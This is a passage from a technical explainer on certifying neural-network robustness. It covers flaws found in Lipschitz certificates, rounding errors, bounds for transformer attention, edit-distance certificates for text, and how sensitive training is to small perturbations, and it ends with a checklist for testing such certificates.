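They then gave the altered digits to a model that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but matched the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that every image within the radius keeps its original label, which is false for many of these images. The objection therefore applies to any certificate, including one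 from a Lipschitz bound.

Training for robustness made networks worse at labeling digits that had been altered enough to change the label people gave them. When alterations were limited to 0.4, an ordinary network's labels for these digits matched people's 51% of the time. Labels from Binary-ABS, a model with 60% accuracy under attack at the same limit, matched 8% of the time. Networks trained to withstand larger changes matched people's labels less often, and even training for changes below 0.1 left a network worse than the ordinary one on these digits.

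### Can a better radius or distance fix this?

For a particular image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. If a model classifies the image correctly and its certified radius is above ε*, it must misclassify the image after that change. But if the distance measure doesn't match human judgement, some harmless changes are larger than ε*, and a certificate with a radius below ε* doesn't cover them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single radius prevents both kinds of error.

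A perfect distance would remove the conflict, but finding one is as hard as the original task. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another, a program with one labelled example per class could classify every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Replacing the norm with a learned similarity measure is at best a partial remedy. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images such a measure rates as more similar to a third.

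A model can be too stable and still score well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small artificial task. The true class is the sign of one feature, which is always −0.5 or 0.5. Another feature is −1 or 1 and, in the cleaned-up dataset, almost always has the same sign. A classifier that uses only the larger feature is accurate and withstands changes of up to 0.99 in the maximum norm, although a change just over 0.5 can reverse the true class. The test set doesn't reveal the mistake because it contains almost no examples in which the two features have opposite signs. Huster and colleagues measured large distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, but these distances don't show how far one can safely extend a certificate, because an edited image that belongs to another class may be much closer than any image in the dataset.

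Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certification is still worthwhile because it ends the cycle in which someone publishes a defence and someone else breaks it. They also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't conflict in principle, because under mild assumptions about the data some function with a bounded Lipschitz constant is both perfectly accurate and robust. This is compatible with the human experiments, because such a function can exist only if no image lies within the radius around an image of another class, and the altered digits break that condition.

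Excessive invariance matters more as the certified radius grows. A limit of 0.4 in the maximum norm lets every pixel change by up to 102 grey levels. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a Euclidean change of 19, far more than a radius of 1 allows. Excessive invariance is therefore a serious objection to the largest radii on handwritten digits but a weak one to current certificates for photographs, whose radii are more likely to be too small to be useful.

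### Does the program do what the theorem requires?

A correct theorem doesn't help if the code that applies it has a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training and certifying networks with small Lipschitz bounds. They trained a digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes leave the network's behaviour and its Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the GloRo code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images the code had certified.

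The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. The code estimated each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 in every round. The code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights are tiny, the true length can be much smaller than 10⁻⁹, so each round shrinks the vector instead of restoring it to length 1. The estimated norm is then far too small, which makes the certified radius far too large.

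Tobler and colleagues found two more faults. When several classes tied for the highest score, the code left all of them out of the comparison with the winner, instead of only the winner itself. As a result, an input with equal scores for every class received a certificate for any radius, even though it lies exactly on a decision boundary. The second fault appeared in a small network with tiny weights, where rounding gave a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the code certified every output at every radius.

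The researchers then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code. The proofs cover both the calculation of the bounds and the final comparison. On a digit classifier trained with the GloRo method, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, while the GloRo code certified 95.76%. The faults made little difference to the result for this honestly trained model. They matter most when the model's supplier has a reason to exaggerate its robustness.

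A buyer can catch gross errors without reading any code by checking whether certified robust accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack at the same radius, which is impossible if the certificate is valid. In the GloRo example, an ordinary attack exposed the problem.

### Is the spectral norm an upper bound?

Even a bug-free implementation of power iteration is unsafe for certification, because its estimate is too low until it reaches the direction that is amplified most. It may never reach that direction if it starts at right angles to it.

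Gram iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm, its largest singular value, from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for power iteration. The method uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value. Each round replaces the matrix A with AᵀA, which squares every singular value and makes the largest one dominate the sum. After n rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes the square root of that number n times.

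A matrix with singular values 2 and 1 has a true spectral norm of 2. Suppose power iteration starts from a unit vector with a component of only 0.1 along the direction the matrix stretches most.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.000002 |

Stopping power iteration after one round, as some training programs do to save time, gives a certified radius 1.7 times too large. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radius slightly too small. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in under 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

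Small errors also multiply across layers. If power iteration underestimates the norm of each of 20 layers by 5%, the product is only 36% of what it should be, and the certified radius is 2.8 times too large. In an ordinary network, the product bound is often so loose that even the underestimate exceeds the true Lipschitz constant. Orthogonal layers leave no such margin, so networks with the tightest bounds most need a calculation that can't underestimate the norms.

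In Gram iteration, the matrix entries grow so quickly that the program has to rescale the matrix in each round and undo the rescaling at the end. For convolutions, the fast version by Delattre and colleagues assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Most image networks pad the edges with zeros instead, so applying the bound to them requires a further argument.

### Does the proof survive rounding?

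The theorems assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, and 1 in double precision. The order of additions can also change the result, and parallel hardware may not always use the same order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a method can correctly bound the real-number model and still fail to bound the deployed one. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. They also built networks that behave differently depending on the machine that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

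Rounding errors in the certifier can also cause false certificates. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples within certified radii even for linear models, whose radii have an exact formula. They prevent this with interval arithmetic that rounds outward, so the true value stays inside the interval.

The verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues avoids that problem by using exact fractions, but its proof still assumes that the network doesn't round. To see whether this matters, Murray tested three ordinary image models in single precision. He found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors about a million times larger without changing the Lipschitz constant. In models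 altered this way, which lost little accuracy, the search refuted 0.25% of the certificates for MNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR-10 at the standard radii.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't repair this. Two inputs can be almost identical and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so the rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps the real-number constant and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the top score and a rival's. The prediction is safe from that rival if

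computed margin − Kε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

where E₀ limits the rounding error at the certified input and E₁ limits it at every other input within ε. Both are necessary because rounding may have raised the margin at one input and lowered it at the other.

This check rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had found. On MNIST it reduced certified robust accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy from 35.95% to 16.96%, because the inputs are very large compared with the certified radius and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Comparing the network with a double-precision copy before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. In 16-bit arithmetic the check certified nothing, which casts doubt on any certificate whose network runs at low precision. Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about LipNeXt's use of reduced precision in training.

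Murray formally proved the theory behind the check, but the Python program that runs it is unverified. The verified program doesn't account for rounding in the network. For an honestly trained single-precision model, rounding is a much smaller risk than a wrong norm or a bug. If the model comes from an untrusted source, the buyer should check for all three.

### A short checklist

1. Make sure the quoted percentage counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.
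2. Ask for the norm, the radius and the scale of the inputs, then convert the radius to grey levels or other familiar units.
3. Calculate the size of a few changes that the application must tolerate, such as a slight shift or a change in brightness. If they fall outside the radius, test them separately.
4. If the radius is large, have people label altered inputs near its edge.
5. Find out how the program calculated each spectral norm. Recalculate any that came from power iteration with a method that bounds them from above.
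6. Attack the model within the certified radius. A single success on a certified input refutes a deterministic certificate.
7. Check that the certificate applies to the same weights and number format as the deployed model. If the weights come from someone you don't trust, require an allowance for rounding.

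## Checking transformers and language models

The certificates described so far apply to classifiers whose layers have known Lipschitz constants. Most language models are transformers, and a standard transformer has no finite global Lipschitz constant because its attention layers have none. Text is also discrete, so a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel value can. A certificate for a language model therefore needs either a modified network or a limited input region, as well as a sensible way to measure changes to text.

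### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of the vectors of all the tokens. To find the weights for one token, the layer multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, takes the dot product of that token's resulting vector with each token's resulting vector, and applies softmax, which gives larger weights to larger dot products.

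Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite number bounds the amplification of this layer. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ),

where a is a learned number other than zero. If xᵢ = 0, all its dot products are 0, so token i attends equally to all n tokens and its output is their mean. At that point, the derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ is

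a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/n.

Spreading the other tokens further apart makes the variance, and therefore the derivative, as large as we like.

For three tokens at 0, r and −r, with a = 1, the derivative of the middle token's output with respect to its own position is 2r²/3 + 1/3. This is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. When r = 100, moving the middle token from 0 to 0.01 changes its dot products with the outer tokens from 0 to 1 and −1. Its attention shifts towards the token at 100, and its output rises from 0 to 57.5.

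Kim and colleagues show that adding bias terms doesn't help. They also warn that training may become unstable when some inputs to an attention layer are close to zero and others are very large.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers usually contain layers that keep the vectors at a fixed size. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm only divides by the vector's length and rescales. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that normalisation keeps the inputs to attention within a ball whose radius depends only on the normalisation layer's parameters. If a vector has 768 entries, the learned scale is 1 and the offset is 0, its length after layer normalisation is always √768, or about 27.7.

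But dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies changes. The vector (0.001, −0.001, 0.001, −0.001) has a standard deviation of 0.001. Adding (0.0001, 0.0001, −0.0001, −0.0001), a change of size 0.0002, moves the normalised output by about 0.2, an amplification of about 1,000. With a standard deviation of 0.00001, the amplification could be 100,000. So the formula has no global Lipschitz bound either.

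Most software adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, which gives the layer a bound. With a typical constant of 10⁻⁵, the layer can amplify changes by at most 1/√10⁻⁵, or about 316, before the learned scale is applied. But 24 such layers still contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰ to the product bound. Newhouse and colleagues note that the official code of LipsFormer, a transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, sets the constant to zero in one kind of normalisation layer, which may leave the network without a bound.

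A network may never produce vectors with such small standard deviations. If their standard deviation is usually 10, the layer usually shrinks changes by a factor of 10. The tester can roughly estimate the amplification on real inputs by measuring the standard deviations there, but a certificate can use a number smaller than 316 only if the tester proves a lower limit on the standard deviation.

### What it costs to restore a bound

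The simplest way to get a finite bound for attention is to limit its inputs to a ball. Let every one of n tokens have length at most R. Castin and colleagues prove that a single attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer, then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here V is the matrix the head applies to the averaged vectors, and A combines the matrices it uses for the dot products. For large R, the bound grows as R²√n, so doubling the radius multiplies it by four, and making the text four times as long doubles it. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, the bound is 39 for a radius of 1 and 3,468 for a radius of 10.

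The factor √n arises when many tokens attend to the same one. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first one, moving that token by 1 can move each of the 100 outputs by 1. The Euclidean size of the output change is then √100, or 10.

Castin and colleagues used power iteration to estimate the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a text 16 times as long had about twice the constant. When they constructed token vectors to be difficult, it grew as √n, the worst case in the theorem. In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow even faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors after normalisation.

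Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, argue that limiting the inputs to a ball is a minor restriction in practice because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. The restriction guarantees a finite bound, but that bound can still be too large to be useful. Castin and colleagues' measurements imply that ‖A‖R² is at least about 100 in BERT and GPT-2. With 1,000 tokens and ‖V‖ = 1, the bound for a single head is then about 11,000. Both models have 12 attention layers, and multiplying 12 such bounds gives more than 10⁴⁸, without counting any other layers.

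Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention formula. Their L2 attention bases the weights on the distance between two tokens, so distant tokens get very little weight:

Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−‖xᵢWQ − xⱼWK‖²/√k),

where WQ and WK are learned matrices and k is the number of columns in each. In the example with tokens at 0, r and −r, and with all weights and k equal to 1, the derivative is about 1.4 for r = 1 and almost exactly 1 for r = 10 and r = 100. Spreading the tokens apart no longer causes a jump because the middle token stops attending to them.

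This gives a bound for inputs of any size, but only if WQ and WK are the same matrix, so it requires training a new model and can't certify an existing one. The bound still depends on the number of tokens, n. In the Euclidean norm, it grows slightly faster than √n, and the part that depends on n is about 590 for 1,000 tokens. In the maximum norm, it grows no faster than log n.

### A small bound or an accurate model

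Newhouse and colleagues kept dot-product attention but limited the weights throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, divided the dot products by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d, and limited the size of the embeddings. They also changed the residual blocks. Instead of adding the correction to the input, each block takes a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α) · input + α · correction, with α = 1/(number of layers).

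If the correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole block. If the constant is larger, the bound can still grow quickly from block to block. With 24 blocks, α = 1/24 and a constant of 256 for every correction, each block multiplies the bound by 11.6, and the bound for all 24 blocks exceeds 10²⁵.

Attention makes this worse because its Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its inputs. The program therefore first calculates how large each layer's activations (the numbers passed between layers) could become, then uses those limits to bound the constant of each attention layer. If the activation limits are loose, the attention bounds are too, and multiplying the bounds across layers compounds the error.

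They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. The table shows four of the networks, including a standard one as a baseline. Accuracy is the share of tokens in held-out text that the network predicts correctly. The largest activation comes from a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
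|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the baseline's accuracy required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A bound that large gives no useful robustness guarantee, because any certified radius would be far smaller than the rounding errors.

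The small activations suggest that the bound is very loose, because its calculation allows for activations that grow from layer to layer, and nothing like that growth occurred on the test batch. The comparison doesn't show that the constrained network amplifies changes less than the baseline, because an activation's size doesn't measure how fast it changes. For example, sin(1,000,000x) never exceeds 1, although its slope reaches a million, while x + 148,480 has large values and a slope of 1. A batch of ordinary text may also miss the inputs that cause the most amplification.

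The other results confirm that activations predict the bound poorly. The network with a bound of 10¹¹⁰ had a larger maximum activation than the one with 10²⁶⁴. A second baseline, also without a bound, reached 37.4% accuracy with a maximum activation of only 1,464. To compare amplification, a tester would have to run power iteration on the networks' Jacobians and search for inputs where the output changes steeply, as for any other trained model.

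The constrained networks did train stably without the usual normalisation layers, while the same design with no limit on its weights diverged. Their small activations may also allow lower-precision arithmetic, which takes less computation. The 16-bit format float16 can represent numbers up to 65,504, which is enough for every activation in the constrained networks but not for the baseline's largest.

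Small Lipschitz bounds are more practical for small transformers. A three-layer network trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and a lower prediction error than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Even the large network's bound of 10 is too big to certify a change of one word. The bound uses the root-mean-square size of each token's vector, which is at most 1 for an embedding. Replacing a token with an unrelated one typically changes its embedding by about √2, so the bound allows the next-token scores to change by a root-mean-square size of about 14. With 50,000 possible next tokens, this is a Euclidean change of about 3,200. To guarantee that the top token stays the same, its score would have to exceed the runner-up's by about 4,500, but a lead of 10 already makes it 22,000 times as likely.

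### Counting edits instead of distances

Distances between embeddings are a poor measure of changes to text. Most vectors between two embeddings don't correspond to any token, so a certificate for a small ball around an embedding may cover no other text. Distance also doesn't track meaning well, because words used in similar contexts often have similar embeddings, even when they are opposites like "hot" and "cold". Inserting a word at the start of a sentence moves every later token by one position, so a position-by-position comparison treats nearly the whole sentence as changed.

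Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much one edit can change the margin between two classes. If this bound is G, the certified radius is margin/G, rounded down to a whole number of edits. For example, with a margin of 2.7 and a G of 1, the prediction is certified against any combination of up to two edits.

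The classifier represents each character by an embedding, applies convolutions, sums the results over all positions and computes the class scores. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants requires a distance that also works for sequences of vectors. The paper uses one called ERP, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one sequence into the other. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new ones.

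Each layer's constant then limits how much the layer can increase that distance. The embedding layer's constant is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. In a convolution, one changed character affects every window that contains it, so the constant is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices for each position in the window. Dividing every layer by its constant during training gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier.

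The table shows accuracy on four datasets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: under attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: under attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.6% | 61.2% | 28.7% | 52.2% | 6.8% |
| Fake-News (news articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

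Certified accuracy comes close to the attack results only on Fake-News, where the test covered just 50 articles. On the other datasets, two edits reduce it to 14% or less. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

A simpler way to check robustness to a single edit is to run the classifier on every variant of the text. An AG-News text has up to 85,686 variants one edit away. Checking them all takes about 29 seconds per text and gives the exact answer, 62.1%, while the Lipschitz certificate takes about 0.01 seconds and certifies 38.8%. With two edits, the number of variants rises into the billions, so checking them all is impractical.

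The constraint also lowers accuracy a lot. In a separate experiment on SST-2, an unconstrained classifier reached 86.1%, but its Lipschitz bound of about 450 was too large to certify any predictions. The 1-Lipschitz version reached 65.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the more common answer.

These classifiers had a single convolutional layer, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why the method doesn't extend to transformers. One typo can change how a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, divides a word, so one edit may change several tokens. Transformers that read individual characters avoid this problem but do poorly on some classification tasks. Standard attention also still has no global Lipschitz bound.

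Randomised smoothing can also certify transformer classifiers, because it treats the classifier as a black box. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves an edit-distance certificate for a smoothed text classifier. In its formula, substitutions are the worst case, so a certificate for r substitutions also covers every mixture of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of change in meaning. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe" takes one edit, and a classifier that detects safety warnings should change its answer. A paraphrase with the same meaning may take 50 edits, far more than any of these certificates cover.

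### How rounding changes a whole answer

A chatbot writes an answer instead of choosing a class. It scores every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. Like a class label, this choice changes abruptly when the top two scores cross, so the written answer has no Lipschitz constant.

Rounding alone can cause such a jump. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart, so two tokens whose scores differ by less than 0.125 may end up tied or in the wrong order. A difference of 0.125 makes one token 13% more likely than the other.

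Rounding errors can differ between runs of the same prompt. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the result. The same prompt may then produce different answers at temperature zero, depending on how busy the server is.

After one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Changing "large" to "big" may hardly affect the rest, but changing "Yes" to "No" may lead the model to justify the opposite conclusion. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance, independent of the others, of being so close to a tie that rounding could change it. Then about 10% of 100-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one such token.

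The probabilities of different answers change more smoothly. Suppose a small disturbance moves every score by at most δ at every step. At temperature 1, the probability of any given token changes by a factor of at most e^(2δ), and the probability of a given n-token answer by at most e^(2nδ). With δ = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound for the whole answer is a factor of about 7.4. Comparing probabilities, where possible, is therefore a better way to measure how much a disturbance affects a model than comparing answers at temperature zero, which hides every change too small to alter which token is chosen and exaggerates the rest.

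### Separating the wording from chance

When a user rewords a question and gets a worse answer, the cause may be the new wording or chance variation in the tokens the model picked. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested language models for both kinds of inconsistency together in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

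The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly in repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

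The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. Weaker models were much less consistent. In a comparison of 12 models, the lowest pass rate was 18.6%, although every model scored at least 98.5% on a measure that credits success within four tries.

If the leading models' errors were purely random, their pass rate would probably have been lower. If passing a family requires four correct answers to each of its four questions, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. An average pass rate of 85.8% suggests that the errors are concentrated in certain families. It doesn't show whether a variation causes the errors in those families or the model is unreliable on every version.

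Two features of the benchmark limit what it can show about small changes. It includes only original questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the pass rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Changing the objects in a picture can also change the correct answer, so a good model should sometimes respond differently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text and symbols.

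To separate the causes, a tester has to change one thing at a time:

| What changes between runs | What stays fixed | Cause of any difference |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Prompt, temperature zero | Rounding |
| Random choice of tokens | Prompt, ordinary temperature | Mostly sampling |
| Wording of the prompt | Temperature, with many runs of each wording | Wording, if the difference is larger than chance explains |

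A tester needs to run each wording more than once, because a model's sampled answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with either of two wordings. One run of each will give one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time, which could look like sensitivity to wording. To reliably detect a real drop from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 runs of each wording. If the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", and the model's probabilities are available, the tester can avoid sampling noise by comparing that token's probability under the two wordings.

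## Testing sensitivity to training data and starting weights

A certificate applies to one finished set of weights. If a developer removes one training example and trains again, the old certificate doesn't cover the new model. Training is also a map from a dataset and starting weights (and, in some methods, a reward signal) to a model, and it can amplify small changes just as a model can.

A Lipschitz bound on the trained model does not limit how much training amplifies small changes to the data or starting weights. Suppose a training procedure returns the score f(x) = x if an even number of training examples have the label "yes", and f(x) = −x if the number is odd. Both scores are 1-Lipschitz and every certified radius is valid, but changing one label reverses every prediction.

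### Perturbing one of two copies

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured the sensitivity of ordinary training with a controlled experiment:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step and copy it.
2. Add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Finish training both copies with the same order of examples, the same random alterations to the images and deterministic arithmetic.
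4. Compare the finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two finished networks were exactly identical, so any difference between them must come from step 2.

The distance between the two networks' weights is an incomplete comparison, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not the function it computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the loss barrier. They mixed the two networks' weights in eleven proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and computed the training loss of each mixture. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions. If two networks each have a loss of 0.1 and an equal mixture of their weights has a loss of 1.1, the barrier is at least 1. A barrier of zero indicates that both runs ended in the same low-loss region.

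Their standard test used ResNet-20, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Perturbing the weights by 0.01% of their size at the start of training produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight by much less than the noise from ordinary hardware was also enough. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's didn't lower the barriers, which suggests the two networks had learned different functions.

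This sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% of the starting size produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in the step size both made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the sensitivity at the start. The effects of batch size and weight decay are less clear because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about them.

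Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, and that the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable. If every training step multiplied the difference between the copies by the same factor, the distance would grow exponentially, and a perturbation ten times larger would produce a final distance ten times larger. The bound Lᵏd for a repeated map therefore poorly predicts how far two training runs will drift apart.

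### Similar accuracy, different predictions

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run after changing the last bit of one weight. This is the smallest change that 32-bit arithmetic allows, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 10.4 percentage points. When training ended after 500 passes, they were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. The final difference in test loss was 18 million times the change in the weight.

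They also trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and the low-level arithmetic. Every source had about the same effect. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points, but two networks typically disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images. Changing one random bit produced roughly as much variation in performance as choosing new starting weights.

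Fixing the random seed therefore doesn't let a developer isolate the effect of a change to the training data, because the changed example alters the weights slightly, which is enough to start the same divergence. The developer has to compare the effect with the variation among runs on unchanged data. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points among runs, reliably detecting a 0.2-point difference in accuracy takes about 25 runs on each dataset.

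The two papers seem to disagree about when training becomes stable, but they perturbed training differently and used different measurements. Summers and Dinneen kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 passes, then introduced new randomness at every later step, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights only once. Two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers for individual images, so a tester who cares about predictions should count disagreements directly.

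### Pre-trained models

Many developers start from a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks tolerate perturbations orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialised networks do. In one test, they pre-trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and perturbed it at the first step of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

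| Perturbation, relative to starting size | Distance between finished weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 39.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 39.46 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 40.41 | 0.00 |

The copies ended up far apart in weights but in the same low-loss region. The largest perturbation was a thousand times the smallest but led to a final distance only 2.5% greater, so its amplification was almost a thousand times lower. An amplification figure for training therefore means little without the size of the initial change. Summers and Dinneen's figure of 18 million is so large mainly because the one-bit change it measures from is so small.

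More pre-training doesn't always make a model more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five language tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. OLMo, a billion-parameter language model, also became less stable with longer pre-training when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that a model can fit its pre-training data too closely and become brittle, but they didn't test this explanation.

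### Algorithmic stability

Experiments like these give lower limits on sensitivity. For an upper bound on the effect of one training example, the standard tool is algorithmic stability. Let f(w; z) be the loss on example z of a model with weights w, and let A(S) be the weights that training on dataset S produces. Training is uniformly stable to within u if, for every example z and every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example,

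E[f(A(S); z)] − E[f(A(S′); z)] ≤ u,

where E is the average over the randomness of training. The same u also limits the expected gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived values of u for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time:

w ← w − α∇f(w; z), with step size α.

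They assume that the loss has Lipschitz constant L and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant β, a property called β-smoothness. Both constants refer to changes in the weights, not in the model's input.

The proof compares two training runs, one on each dataset of n examples, that make the same random choices, and tracks the distance between their weights. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both datasets contain. Both runs then apply the same update, which multiplies the distance by at most the update's Lipschitz constant. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2αL to the distance. The difference between the two models' losses is at most L times the final distance.

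The result depends on the shape of the loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, and an m-strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction.

| Loss | Step size | Lipschitz constant of the update | Bound u after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-strongly convex | Constant, at most 1/β | 1 − αm | 2L²/(mn) |
| Convex | At most 2/β | 1 | (2L²/n) × sum of the step sizes |
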